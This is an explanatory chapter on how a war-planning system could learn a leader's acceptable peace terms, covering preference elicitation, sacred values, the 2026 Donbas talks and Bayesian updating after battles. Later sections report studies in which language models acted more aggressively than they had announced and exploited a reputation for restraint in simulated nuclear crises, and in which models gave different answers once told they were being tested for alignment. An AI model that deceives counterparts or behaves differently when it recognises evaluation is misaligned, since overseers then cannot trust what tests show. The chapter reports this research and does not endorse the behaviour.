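### Keeping every scoring rule that fits

Robust ordinal regression, a method from operations research, recovers some of the missing trade-offs from the leader's rankings. It assumes that he judges packages roughly by adding up a value for each issue, as in a weighted score. Arvia's staff had found two sets of weights that fitted all their leader's answers but differed on reparations. This method would keep both, along with every other scoring rule that fits, and check what they all have in common.

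Suppose the staff ask two more questions, leaving the border arrangement aside. The leader would accept three districts if they came with both a guarantee and reparations. He would refuse four districts without a guarantee and three districts with a guarantee, but he prefers the four-district deal. That preference is useful even though he would refuse both deals. Both earlier sets of weights rank the two deals in the opposite order, so the planner discards those weights. Many other sets still fit his answers. One gives 70 points to territory, 6 to the guarantee and 24 to reparations, with a threshold of 34. Another gives 80, 7 and 13, with a threshold of 39.

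| Package | Score under 70/6/24 (needs 34) | Score under 80/7/13 (needs 39) | Surviving rules that accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four districts, reparations, no guarantee | 52 | 45 | All |
| Three districts, reparations, no guarantee | 45 | 37 | Some |
| Two districts, reparations, guarantee | 44 | 36 | Some |
| Two districts, guarantee, no reparations | 20 | 23 | None |

Nobody has asked the leader about four districts with reparations and no guarantee, and no deal he has accepted is worse on every issue. The package still passes under every rule because he prefers four districts alone to three with a guarantee. Adding the same reparations to both deals adds the same number of points, so four districts with reparations scores higher than three with a guarantee and reparations, which he has said he would accept.

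For each package, the computer searches for the surviving rules that are strictest and most lenient toward it. If the package is acceptable under the strictest rule, it is acceptable under all of them, and if it is unacceptable under the most lenient, it is acceptable under none. The planner can act on those two groups and take the packages in between to the leader, using a method to choose which comparison to ask about first.

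The verdict "all accept" covers only rules that add up separate values for each issue. Corvia's leader valued land more when a guarantee protected it, and a leader like him could refuse a package that passes every such rule. If no such rule fits a leader's answers, either he has contradicted himself or the issues affect each other's value, and the staff should find out which before correcting anything.

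### Pairs that a leader leaves uncompared

A leader may refuse to rank two packages, or may be unable to. His ranking is then partial, and the planner should not record the gap as a tie. If a leader is indifferent between two treaties, a small improvement to one, such as releasing a few prisoners earlier, will make him choose it. If he still cannot choose, he had not judged them equal.

The gap matters little when both packages rank above "fight on", since he would sign either, and the planner can show him both. It matters a great deal when he cannot compare a package with "fight on" itself. The planner should then neither recommend signing the package nor plan as though he had refused it. It can look for operations that keep the offer open, such as holding the line instead of starting the long offensive, and tell him how many people are likely to die in each week of delay.

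A planner that treats uncompared packages as interchangeable can also agree to a series of changes that ends in a worse deal. Suppose Beland offers Arvia four districts and a guarantee that starts next year. Beland then proposes to replace the guarantee with reparations. Arvia's leader cannot say which he prefers, so the planner agrees. Beland next proposes to replace the reparations with a guarantee that starts in three years. The leader cannot rank these either, and the planner agrees again. Arvia now has the first offer, but with the guarantee delayed by two years. To prevent this, the planner should compare each new offer with every earlier one that was available, not only the latest.

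### Issues that leaders refuse to trade

Some leaders say that one issue comes before everything else. Taken literally, this is a lexicographic priority, named after the way dictionaries order words, in which the second letter counts only when the first letters match. If a leader put five issues in order of importance, the planner could sort all 1,024 packages without asking anything else.

Few leaders who say that one issue matters above all others would accept what a strict ranking implies. A leader with a lexicographic priority on territory would give up the return of every prisoner and all reconstruction money for one more street. If the planner applied the same rule to chances, it would recommend another year of war to raise the odds of winning that street by a tenth of a percentage point. Most such leaders probably have an issue floor in mind, above which they would trade normally.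 President Trump's remark that the nuclear question was the only thing that mattered in the Iran talks could express either a lexicographic priority or an issue floor. Staff can find out which by asking whether he would give up everything else for a slightly better nuclear term.

Some people hold what psychologists call sacred values, which they believe, as a matter of principle, nobody should exchange for material goods, however much is offered. *Sacred bounds on the rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports experiments with Palestinian and Israeli participants on compromises over issues they considered sacred. Violent opposition to a compromise rose when material incentives were offered for it, and fell when the adversary made a symbolic compromise over one of its own sacred values.

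A weighted score that gives money a positive weight cannot reproduce this reaction, because adding a payment always raises the total. A CP-net can represent that the leader prefers no payment if the treaty asks him to give up a holy site, and prefers the payment otherwise. A planner using the CP-net would then improve its offer by replacing the money with a symbolic concession.

Leaders may not react as the participants did. *Reframing Sacred Values* draws on surveys of random samples from three groups in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict, and on interviews with leaders, to compare leaders' responses with those of their constituents. It argues that the parties can overcome some of these barriers by framing the issues differently. *What Sustains Wars* is more pessimistic, and predicts that business-like negotiation would probably fail in conflicts of this type. It quotes a 2009 interview with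 Ramadan Shallah, then head of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, who said, "Don't ask me what the political solution is to be," and added that he would never accept the existence of Israel. He was declining to draw up a ranking, and if he had, it would have put no settlement with Israel above "fight on".

### The flag at the checkpoint

In the first half of 2026, talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States concentrated on a demilitarised zone in the Donbas, the region of eastern Ukraine that Russia wants in full. Adevărul's *Teritorii în schimbul păcii*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Ukrainska Pravda, quotes an unnamed senior Ukrainian official on how the talks ended. The parties had been working on troop withdrawal, the zone's administration and an American part in running it when someone asked which flag would fly over the entry point. President Putin said it had to be the Russian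 one, the Ukrainians said it had better not be, and, in the official's account, the process collapsed over that question.

Other accounts from the time do not mention a flag. 444.hu's *Putyin embere szerint amíg nem vonulnak ki az ukránok a Donbaszból* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that the talks had paused in late February after the parties had solved almost every technical question. Russia still demanded that Ukraine leave the parts of the Donetsk region that Ukraine held, Ukraine wanted a ceasefire along the front line, and the American envoys had turned to the war with Iran. Kyiv Independent's *The trade-off Ukraine won't make* describes a meeting at which American officials dismissed the idea of special zones and indicated that Russia was counting on a Ukrainian withdrawal. In the Adevărul article, another Ukrainian official similarly says that Russia wanted Ukraine to leave the zone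 and wanted to move in itself, whatever the zone was called.

So the flag may have mattered in itself, or it may have been the point at which both sides had to admit that they disagreed about who would control the land. The Ukrainians, as quoted, objected only to a Russian flag, so if the symbol was the problem, a neutral flag or no flag might have satisfied them. If control was the problem, a different flag would not have helped.

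A ranked list can separate concern for symbols from concern for control if it treats the flag and the policing of the zone as different issues. Ukraine's leader could rank a checkpoint with a Russian flag and international police against one with Russian police and no flag. Preferring the second would mean that the symbol matters more to him than the police. Putin's public statements since then suggest that he cares more about control. On 12 November, the broadcaster CNA reported, he rejected "grey" zones and said that the only line of demarcation was the state border.

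Kyiv has tried to make territory one part of a wider agreement on European security. According to Outlook India's *The Price Of Ukraine's NATO Ambition*, American negotiators asked in November whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas in return for NATO membership. President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine would not voluntarily give up its territory, but that he could put a comprehensive settlement to a referendum if it included credible security guarantees, a strong and well-funded army and reconstruction aid. A planner should therefore record that Ukraine refuses to cede land as a standalone concession, and leave blank whether it would prefer any larger package that included a withdrawal to fighting on. In early December, Kurir's *VITKOF* still described Donetsk as the main obstacle, although the Americans wanted the parties to approve territory and guarantees in a single agreement.

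### Can an issue be indivisible?

Political scientists disagree about whether an object that the parties cannot split, such as a shrine or a flagpole, can cause a war. Powell describes several who think it can. Ron Hassner argues that people often see sacred places as inherently indivisible, and that the longer a territorial dispute lasts, the more they see the land that way. Stacie Goddard argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims while they bargain.

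Powell replies that both sides would do better to draw lots for the object than to fight over it, so the real obstacle is a commitment problem, meaning that the loser might not honour the result. His argument depends on leaders caring only about their odds of getting the object and the costs of fighting. A leader offended by an offer of money for a shrine might be more offended by a lottery for it, and prefer to lose it in battle. Ginges and colleagues tested payments rather than lotteries, so their experiments support this objection only indirectly.

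The staff can test this with their own leader by adding a lottery to his list, in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war and an outside force makes the loser comply. If he ranks the lottery above "fight on", Powell's argument holds for him, and the planner should look for ways to enforce a deal. If he ranks it below, even though he trusts the outside force, the planner should treat the issue as a floor. The planner should also record the date of his ranking because, if Goddard is right, a leader who spends the summer telling voters that the shrine is beyond compromise may rank the lottery lower by autumn.

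### Looking for overlap between two rankings

Given each side's ranking of outcomes, the planner can sort packages by whether both leaders rank them above "fight on". Beland's leader insists on keeping six of the ten districts, would accept a guarantee if that condition is met, and has said nothing about reparations.

| Package for Arvia | Arvia | Beland | In the zone of agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
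| Four districts, guarantee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Four districts, reparations, no guarantee | Yes, under every rule | Unknown | Possibly |
| Three districts, reparations, no guarantee | Yes, under some rules | Unknown | Possibly |
| Five districts, no guarantee | Yes | No | No |

A single "yes" in the last column shows that the zone is not empty. The planner can also drop any package that both leaders rank below the same alternative. But it cannot measure how far a package exceeds either side's minimum. Corvia's planner could report that package P exceeds the enemy's minimum by one point. Arvia's has no such figure for four districts and a guarantee, so it cannot tell whether a bad week for either army would remove that package from the zone. It can partly make up for this by asking its own leader where he would rank "fight on" if Arvia's army were doing better. The package that stays above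 "fight on" through the largest improvement is the one he is least likely to abandon before the signing.

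## Learning a leader's preferences from choices and statements

A leader can give the planner his preferences as weights or a ranked list. The planner can also estimate them from his answers to short comparisons, his past decisions, his speeches and papers, or surveys of the people he governs. Any such estimate depends on an assumption about how a person's preferences affect what he says and does. If that assumption is wrong, more evidence may only make the planner more confident in a wrong estimate.

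### Fitting utilities to a leader's answers

In a paired comparison, the staff ask the leader to choose between two packages, or between a package and fighting on. People don't answer such questions with perfect consistency, so the standard choice model, called the logit, gives only the chance of each answer. Let U(x) and U(y) be the utilities of two options, meaning how much the leader values them. The chance that he prefers x to y is:

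P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(U(x) − U(y)) / s))

If he values the two equally, the chance that he chooses x is one half, and it rises towards 1 as x becomes more valuable to him than y. The number s measures how erratic his answers are. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls people who choose this way noisily rational.

If s is 0.05 for A's leader in the invented war between A and B, he accepts an offer at his minimum half the time, an offer 0.05 above it 73 percent of the time, and an offer 0.15 above it 95 percent of the time.

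His staff don't know his minimum, so they ask him about five offers. He refuses 0.30 and 0.40, accepts 0.45, refuses 0.50 and accepts 0.60. He has contradicted himself, since nobody who would take 0.45 should turn down 0.50. The staff can still calculate how likely he would have been to give exactly these answers for any minimum he might have:

| If his minimum were | Chance of these five answers |
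|---|---|
| 0.40 | 3.8% |
| 0.45 | 8.9% |
| 0.48 | 10.6% |
| 0.50 | 10.2% |
| 0.55 | 6.0% |

The best fit is about 0.48, and the staff can reach it without deciding which of the two conflicting answers was a mistake. But 0.50 fits almost as well, and 0.55 is more than half as likely as 0.48 to produce these answers, so the planner should work with a range until the leader has answered more questions. When a settlement covers several issues, the utility of a package is its weighted score, and the computer searches for the weights that make the leader's answers most likely. Robust ordinal regression, by contrast, fails when a leader contradicts himself.

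The method always produces numbers, even for a leader who has no settled preferences. *The Prompt War* (Chupilkin, 2025) sets three conditions for treating a language model's answers about military intervention as preferences, and staff can apply them to a leader. He should give similar answers when staff repeat or reword a question, a simple sum of weights should explain most of his choices, and each weight should point in the expected direction. If a weight points the other way, staff have reason to ask him about it, because it may not be an error. McNaughton, for example, saw some value in American losses.

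### Choosing the next question

Leaders have little time for questionnaires. One rule for choosing questions, called minimax regret, is to ask the one that would most reduce the worst mistake the planner could still make. The size of a mistake is its regret, which is the value of the best available option minus the value of the one chosen.

Suppose B lets A choose one of three draft treaties. A's staff think their leader may hold any of three sets of weights for land, the port and reparations. The table shows each draft's score under each set and, in the last column, the largest regret A could suffer by choosing it.

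| Draft | Land first (70/10/20) | Port first (20/70/10) | Money first (30/20/50) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent of the land | 63 | 18 | 27 | 58 |
| Half the land, and reparations | 55 | 20 | 65 | 56 |
| 30 percent of the land, and the port | 31 | 76 | 29 | 36 |

If the planner had to choose now, it would take the third draft, because that choice can cost the leader at most 36 points. The staff have time for one question and consider three:

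- **The port alone, or all the land alone?** If he picks the port, the third draft is exactly right. If he picks the land, the planner takes the second draft, which can cost him at most 8 points.
- **Reparations alone, or all the land alone?** If he picks reparations, the second draft is exactly right. If he picks the land, the planner keeps the third draft, which can still cost him 32 points.
- **All the land, or the port and reparations together?** If he picks the land, the first draft is exactly right. If he doesn't, the possible loss is still 36 points.

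The staff should ask about the port. In the worst case, the last question gains them nothing, though it may seem the most natural way to find out whether territory matters most to the leader. With only three drafts, they could show him all three. They need the method when there are too many packages to show, as with the 1,024 versions of a five-issue treaty.

Minimax regret ignores how likely each set of weights is. Even if the staff are almost certain that the leader cares little about the port, under this rule they will still use his time to rule out the possibility that he cares a lot. They could instead give each set a probability and choose the question that most reduces the average mistake, but they might have to invent the probabilities, and a low average can hide a small chance of a terrible treaty. Minimax regret also treats each answer as exact, so the staff should ask him any decisive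 question twice, in different words.

A few well-chosen questions can also be more informative than a large archive. Suppose the staff want to know whether A's leader has a minimum of 0.45 or 0.55, and the archive holds 200 occasions on which he refused an offer of 0.20. He would almost certainly have refused 0.20 in either case. With s at 0.05, the 200 refusals together raise the odds in favour of 0.55 by a factor of about 3.2. A single refusal of 0.50 raises them by a factor of 2.7, and two separate refusals by a factor of 7.4. The figure for the archive also assumes that he made a new decision each time. If he decided once and repeated himself 199 times, the archive provides almost no evidence.

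### Two leaders who refuse the same offer

The right questions can establish a leader's minimum without establishing the reasons for it. Two possible leaders of A both refuse an offer of 0.40:

| | Believed chance of winning | Expected cost of fighting | Minimum now | Minimum if he comes to believe 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First leader | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Second leader | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

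The two leaders would accept and refuse the same offers as long as their beliefs did not change, so the planner could not tell them apart however many offers it observed. If an offensive then failed, both leaders put their chances at 0.5, and B offered 0.20, the first leader would still rather fight, but the second would gladly accept. A planner that had mistaken the second leader for the first would advise him against a peace he wants.

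The staff can separate the two cases by asking the leader how likely he thinks he is to win, or by stating the odds in the question, such as "If our chance of winning were exactly one half, would you take 0.20?" Old decisions can separate them only if someone recorded the forecast each decision was based on.

These remedies assume that the leader acts sensibly on his beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that without some assumption of this kind, even an observer who knew what a person would do in every situation could not work out what he wants. They describe a person as a reward function, which sets out what he wants, and a decision procedure, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes his biases and errors. For any set of wants, some decision procedure, however strange, would lead to the same behaviour.

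A leader who refuses 0.40 may want more land and be pursuing it sensibly. He may also want nothing and refuse offers out of habit, or want to lose the war but be so incompetent that he always does the opposite of what would help him lose. Scientists usually choose the simplest of several explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that some absurd explanations are among the simplest, and that a leader who always acts against his own goals is about as simple to describe as a sensible one. Parts of this argument are only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and researchers have not agreed on which languages count as reasonable.

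No government would field a planner that inferred its leader wanted to lose, and programmers exclude that possibility without noticing. The result matters more in practice where sensible people disagree about what counts as an error. A's leader might refuse 0.40 because 20,000 of his soldiers have died and he feels that settling for so little would dishonour them. If this is a mistake, the planner should leave past deaths out of his minimum, as the bargaining model does. But if he really values honouring the dead, his minimum is higher than the model's figure.

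Moral philosophers also disagree about past losses. Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon (2026), in *Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?*, mention one theorist who argues that leaders should ignore these losses, another who thinks the losses make peace more urgent, and a third who thinks they may add to the duty to keep fighting. The leader's behaviour cannot settle which view the planner should adopt. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a choice a normative assumption. The leader should approve it openly, because otherwise a programmer will make the choice for him when choosing the software.

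Noisy rationality is itself an assumption of this kind. It treats errors as random, so that they cancel out over many answers. If a leader makes the same error every time, such as overrating his air force, the planner will mistake the error for a preference and grow more confident in it with each answer.

### Past decisions, speeches and private papers

Past decisions are better evidence than interviews in one way, because the leader had to live with the result. But few leaders negotiate the end of more than one or two wars, and each decision was made in circumstances that may not recur. President Trump's decision to sign the June 2026 memorandum with Iran, for example, depended on his belief that he could resume the war. Private papers can show the expectations behind a decision. Accounts of the Japanese council in August 1945 include the forecasts of Togo and Anami as well as their votes.

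Speeches are plentiful, but many are also bargaining moves. Suppose A's leader has a minimum of 0.45 and demands 0.70 in each of 50 speeches. A planner that treats the speeches as honest answers will wrongly conclude that he would refuse 0.60, and every further speech will strengthen that conclusion. The planner could try to correct for exaggeration by comparing his earlier demands with the deals he later signed, but this fails when he most wants the other side to believe him, because he may then state his real minimum or exaggerate more than ever. Learning from speeches also means that the leader cannot bluff the enemy without misleading his own planner. It is safer for the planner to rely on private answers and use speeches mainly to estimate which concessions he would find embarrassing.

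*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides a complete record of what language models announced, intended and did as leaders in simulated crises, which no archive of a real war can offer for a human leader. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, each player forecast the other's move, announced an intended action and privately chose a real one, which could be different.

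The announcements matched the actions about 70 percent of the time on average, but the rate varied with the level of conflict. At low levels, Claude Sonnet 4 did what it had announced 84 percent of the time. In the middle range, which included the first use of tactical nuclear weapons, it 70 percent of the time acted more aggressively than it had announced. An observer who had judged its reliability from the low-conflict turns would have been wrong once the conflict escalated.

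Records of past actions could also mislead. GPT-5.2 held back in games without a deadline and lost all four it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six of eight. In two of these, Gemini 3 Flash cited GPT-5.2's record of restraint in its written reasoning just before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and story.

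The games also included accidents, in which the software replaced a player's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. GPT-5.2 twice ended up in an all-out nuclear war this way after choosing a less extreme action. An observer who saw only its actions, not its choices, would have concluded that it was willing to start such a war. Real archives can mislead in the same way, for instance when a local commander breaks a ceasefire without orders. The percentages from these games describe language models and would not carry over to heads of government.

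### What a population would accept

Surveys can reach thousands of people who have no reason to bluff an enemy. In a conjoint experiment, researchers show each respondent descriptions whose features vary at random, ask which they prefer, and infer from the choices how much each feature matters. Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon ran one with 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022 for *At any cost* (2024). They repeated it between December 2024 and January 2025 with 2,580 people in the parts of Ukraine that Russia did not occupy.

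Each respondent saw four pairs of strategies for pursuing the war and chose one from each pair. A strategy combined five features:

- **Territory:** no concessions, recognising Crimea as Russian, or recognising Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as Russian.
- **Political outcome:** full autonomy with the option of joining the EU or NATO, negotiated neutrality, or a ceasefire with a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.
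- **Costs:** the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers killed and the risk of a Russian nuclear strike, each as a separate feature.

In the second survey, half the respondents saw the original costs over three months of fighting. The others saw much higher costs over a year, with up to 160,000 soldiers killed instead of 24,000 and a nuclear risk of up to 45 percent instead of 15.

| | July 2022 | Winter 2024–25 |
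|---|---|---|
| Change in the chance of choosing a strategy if it gives up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
| Change in that chance if it leaves a Russian-controlled government | −36 points | about −31 points |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| With that outcome excluded, chose full territorial integrity when they could | 72% | 65% |

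When one strategy in the pair promised a better territorial or political outcome, each cost shifted choices by less than 6 percentage points. Costs mattered more when the outcomes were the same. This pattern resembles a lexicographic priority, in which a person considers costs only to break a tie. Dill and colleagues conclude that Ukrainians still reject Russian control whatever the cost of resisting, while their opposition to neutrality and territorial concessions has weakened.

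A weighted score could produce some of the same pattern. In the logit model, a cost that turns an even choice into 62 to 38 would turn an 88 to 12 choice only into 92 to 8, because most people would already choose the better outcome. Stronger evidence against a weighted score is that respondents who saw higher costs chose in much the same way as the others. But both versions of the survey described each death toll as roughly half, the same as or twice an earlier toll, so people who paid attention to those comparisons rather than the numbers would have seen the same costs in both. Random answers would also favour full territorial integrity in two choices out of four, so the 65 percent figure is consistent with many people being willing to trade some land.

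Opposition to concessions may have softened for reasons that the survey could not separate, which is the same problem as with the two leaders. Some respondents may have come to care less about the land. Others may have cared as much as ever but doubted that a strategy promising a full Russian withdrawal would deliver it. A poll cited by Dill and colleagues found that belief in a Ukrainian victory had dropped from 97 percent at the start of the invasion to 88 percent by the end of 2024.

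The results can help a planner estimate Ukraine's win-set, the set of agreements that could win approval at home. This is useful because President Zelenskyy has said that he could put a comprehensive settlement to a referendum. Respondents who trusted him most were less willing to compromise, so he might find it hardest to persuade his firmest supporters. But a 12-point drop in the chance of choosing a strategy does not predict how many people would vote for a given treaty. The survey included no security guarantees, which Ukraine has made a condition of any such referendum. Every territorial concession in it involved recognising land as Russian, so it cannot be used to estimate support for a ceasefire along the front without recognition. Respondents also compared war strategies, each with a stated outcome, and did not weigh a treaty against the uncertain result of fighting on.

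The survey is even weaker evidence of Zelenskyy's own reservation point. He sees military forecasts that the public does not, and he may have different priorities. He might insist on better terms than voters would, or accept worse ones. A planner that treated the public's answers as his would also be relying on opinions from January 2025, before the 2026 talks on a demilitarised zone in the Donbas.

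### What a model assumes when nobody gives it a bottom line

If a government asks a language model to plan a war without giving it any settlement terms, the model's training and instructions will determine which outcomes its advice favours. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0 made Russia's decisions against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The institute prompted the model to weigh strategic aims, escalation risks and institutional pressures and produce a single national decision each turn. A government could question a similar stand-in for an enemy leader who will not answer, or for its own leader when he is busy. However, any minimum terms it obtained would come from the prompt and the model's training, and might have little to do with what the real leader would accept.

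In *The Prompt War*, Chupilkin tried to isolate the weight that models themselves give to different factors by providing almost no context. The prompt made the model the leader of "country A" and asked how willing it was, from 0 to 100, to order a full-scale invasion. Seven factors could each be high or low, which gave 128 versions of the prompt. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite each answered every version ten times.

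The six models' average score was 19, with individual averages ranging from 2.8 for GPT-5 to almost 40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. Across all six, high domestic support raised the score by 14 points and a high chance of victory raised it by 13, while high military casualties lowered it by less than 4. The weights fitted five models' answers well but explained only 6 percent of the variation in GPT-5's answers, at least half of which were zero. GPT-5's score also varied with the stated purpose of the war, averaging about 20 for a humanitarian intervention and under 3 for a war that served great-power competition.

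The most worrying result for a planner is that the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not measurably change when Chupilkin varied the numerical size of the economic shock. A planner that ignored economic damage would underestimate the cost of fighting on, set its side's minimum too high and reject offers that the leader should accept. The experiment cannot show that a model would do this, because Chupilkin asked the models about starting a war and included no peace offer to compare with fighting.

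The emphasis on victory has persisted in newer models. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, put a similar question to 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, using five factors and 32 scenarios. The chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models. Civilian deaths came second overall, ahead of domestic support. The wording changed between the two studies, so it is hard to compare them closely.

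Chupilkin then added one sentence to the start of the prompt, telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values. The average score fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing to start the war. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's average fell from 26.8 to almost zero. Civilian deaths became the strongest influence on 12 models, mainly because the chance of success and domestic support lost influence. Chupilkin did not preregister the study and says it does not establish deception in any model. Whether or not the models were deceptive, a government whose inspection is recognizable as a test may find different weights from those the planner applies in a real campaign.

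Payne's crisis games came closer to testing settlement, because the players could concede. Their options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and eight were concessions. In 21 games no model chose a concession, even when it was losing badly. The most accommodating move any model made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of all actions. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than giving in, or that the models reason as if any concession would be disastrous for their reputation.

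The rules of the games may also explain why models refused to concede. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, and no player had a stated minimum or a settlement that would have left both sides better off than playing on. If a compromise earns a player nothing, refusing to concede can be sensible. So the games do not show that a model would refuse good peace terms if its government had specified them. They are a warning against leaving the terms out, since a planner that has learned only to win may never propose a settlement. The price negotiations run by Bergemann and colleagues suggest that models usually respect a limit when they have one, but those tests did not involve an army losing ground.

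A government can use Chupilkin's method to check a planner that has learned from its leader. The staff ask both about the same varied packages, fit weights to each set of answers, and compare the weights. If the leader gives the security guarantee twice the weight that the planner does, the staff should correct the planner before it ranks any campaigns. The questions should look like ordinary planning requests and state the odds of victory. The staff should also keep some of the leader's answers out of the training data, because a planner that had seen all of them could reproduce them perfectly and still use its own weights when Beland offered a new package.

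## Revising the acceptable set during the war and deciding who may accept a settlement

Weights, rankings and learned preferences record what a leader would accept on the day he answered the questions. Each later battle changes what he can expect from further fighting, so a planner that keeps the old minimum will misjudge offers even if that minimum was right when he gave it.

### How a failed offensive lowers the minimum

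In the invented war between A and B, A had a 0.6 chance of winning and expected costs of 0.15, so its leader's minimum was 0.45 of the province. Suppose A's staff calculated the 0.6 from two possibilities. They think A's army has a two-thirds chance of being strong, in which case it would win 70 percent of the time, and a one-third chance of being weak, in which case it would win 40 percent of the time. The weighted average is 2/3 × 0.7 + 1/3 × 0.4 = 0.6.

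A launches an offensive, and it fails. The staff believe that a strong army would fail 20 percent of the time and a weak one 80 percent. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability when new evidence arrives, weighs the two explanations:

- The army is strong and failed anyway: 2/3 × 0.2 = 0.133
- The army is weak and failed: 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.267

Since 0.133 is a third of the total, the chance that A is strong drops from 2/3 to 1/3. A's chance of winning falls to 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5. If the costs ahead have not changed, the minimum settlement it will accept falls to 0.35.

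B now offers 0.40. A's leader would rather take it than fight on, but a planner still using the old minimum of 0.45 recommends refusing and plans the next attack. If B has drawn the same conclusion from the battle, the most it will concede has dropped from 0.80 to 0.70, so a demand for 0.75, which would have ended the war last week, is now too high and prolongs it. If the offensive had succeeded, the chance that A is strong would have risen to 8/9 and A's minimum to about 0.52, and the same planner would have wrongly recommended accepting 0.48.

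Further failures would lower the minimum by less each time:

| Failed offensives | Chance that A is strong | Chance of winning | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.41 | 0.26 |

The minimum cannot fall below 0.25 here, because the staff did not consider an army that wins less than 40 percent of the time. If A's army is weaker than that, ten more defeats will not correct the planner.

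When the sides dispute several issues, a fall in the value of fighting on enlarges the acceptable set. A's leader valued the land at 0.5 and the port at 0.3, so the port with a fifth of the land is worth 0.40 to him. He would have refused it before the offensive and would accept it afterwards. In a ranked list, "fight on" drops below such packages. A floor on the return of prisoners may not move, since it never depended on the odds of winning. The war can also change the packages themselves. If shelling wrecks the port, the leader has to revalue every package that includes it.

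### What each side learns from battles and refusals

One theory of how wars end centers on the idea that fighting changes what each side will accept. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) models two states that take turns making offers. After each refusal they fight a battle over one military objective, and a state that loses all its objectives loses the war.

In this model, a defeat can lower A's chance of winning the war in two ways. Suppose there are four objectives, A holds two of them, and A wins each battle 60 percent of the time. Its chance of eventually taking all four is about 69 percent. If it loses one battle, it holds only one objective and its chance falls to 42 percent, even though its army is as good as before. If A is also unsure how good its army is, the defeat lowers its estimate of the army's quality too. A planner has to account for both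 the lost objective and the lower estimate.

In Slantchev's model, one of two states does not know whether its opponent is weak, moderately strong or strong. If both sides care enough about the future, the war lasts at most two battles. The uncertain state opens with an offer that only a weak opponent would accept. After one battle, a moderately strong opponent proposes terms that the uncertain state accepts, while a strong opponent makes a demand that it expects the uncertain state to refuse. After a second battle, the uncertain state offers terms good enough for the strong opponent.

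In this sequence, the uncertain state learns more from refusals than from battles. Battles are noisy evidence because a weak army sometimes wins, though nobody can fake the results for long. Because a refusal is a deliberate choice, it is more precise evidence, but it can also be a bluff. A state that bluffs must then fight another battle, which discourages bluffing.

Suppose B already knows whether A's army is strong, and A demands 0.70 before its offensive. B would concede up to 0.90 to a strong A but only 0.60 to a weak one. If B never bluffed, a refusal would prove that A was weak and cut A's minimum from 0.45 to 0.25, twice the effect of the failed offensive. If B would refuse half the time even when A was strong, a refusal would lower A's minimum only to 0.40. A planner that learns only from battle reports misses this evidence, while one that treats every refusal as proof of weakness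 lets B lower A's minimum by bluffing.

Slantchev's principle of convergence holds that fighting stops providing useful information once the two sides agree on how likely each outcome is, which can happen without either side expecting defeat. He concludes that war aims must change for a war to end. A planner with fixed aims would therefore obstruct the process that leads to peace.

Other models make learning slower or more one-sided. In Robert Powell's 2001 model, as Slantchev describes it, only the less informed state makes offers, and it concedes more after every refusal. It can never become more optimistic, whereas A would after a victory. Fearon and Jin's draft paper *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021) finds that wars over disputed military capability can last a long time even when the sides can exchange offers frequently. The chance of a negotiated settlement starts high, falls, and later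 rises again.

A side can also fail to learn what its enemy wants. In September 2001 the Taliban could see that the United States was after Osama bin Laden, but not whether it also meant to overthrow them. *Slow to Learn* uses this example and shows that bargaining while fighting doesn't fully reveal how much one side wants to conquer, because delay is no worse for an enemy with large aims than for one with small aims. If A is uncertain about B's ambitions rather than about its own army, its planner should infer much less from a refusal.

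### Whether leaders' demands follow the fighting

Historical studies offer some support for the theory. Slantchev cites work by Forster and by Goemans in which both sides altered their demands after recent successes and failures. He also cites Pillar's finding that offers made during the fighting depended heavily on dramatic battlefield events, and that the two sides' positions converged over time even without a decisive battle. *Words of War*, which covers two centuries of wars, finds that battlefield trends and outside pressure together explain a great deal about how states approach negotiations. This is evidence about when and why states talk, but a state can enter talks without lowering its minimum.

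Scholars still disagree about how much news from the front promotes settlement (*Learning from the Battlefield*, 2016). One explanation for long wars, from Fearon's *Fighting Rather than Bargaining*, is that leaders are overoptimistic for reasons other than a lack of information. Each side then believes its own offers are serious and the other's are not, and only prolonged fighting corrects these beliefs. Fully rational leaders would learn faster because they would learn from the offers themselves.

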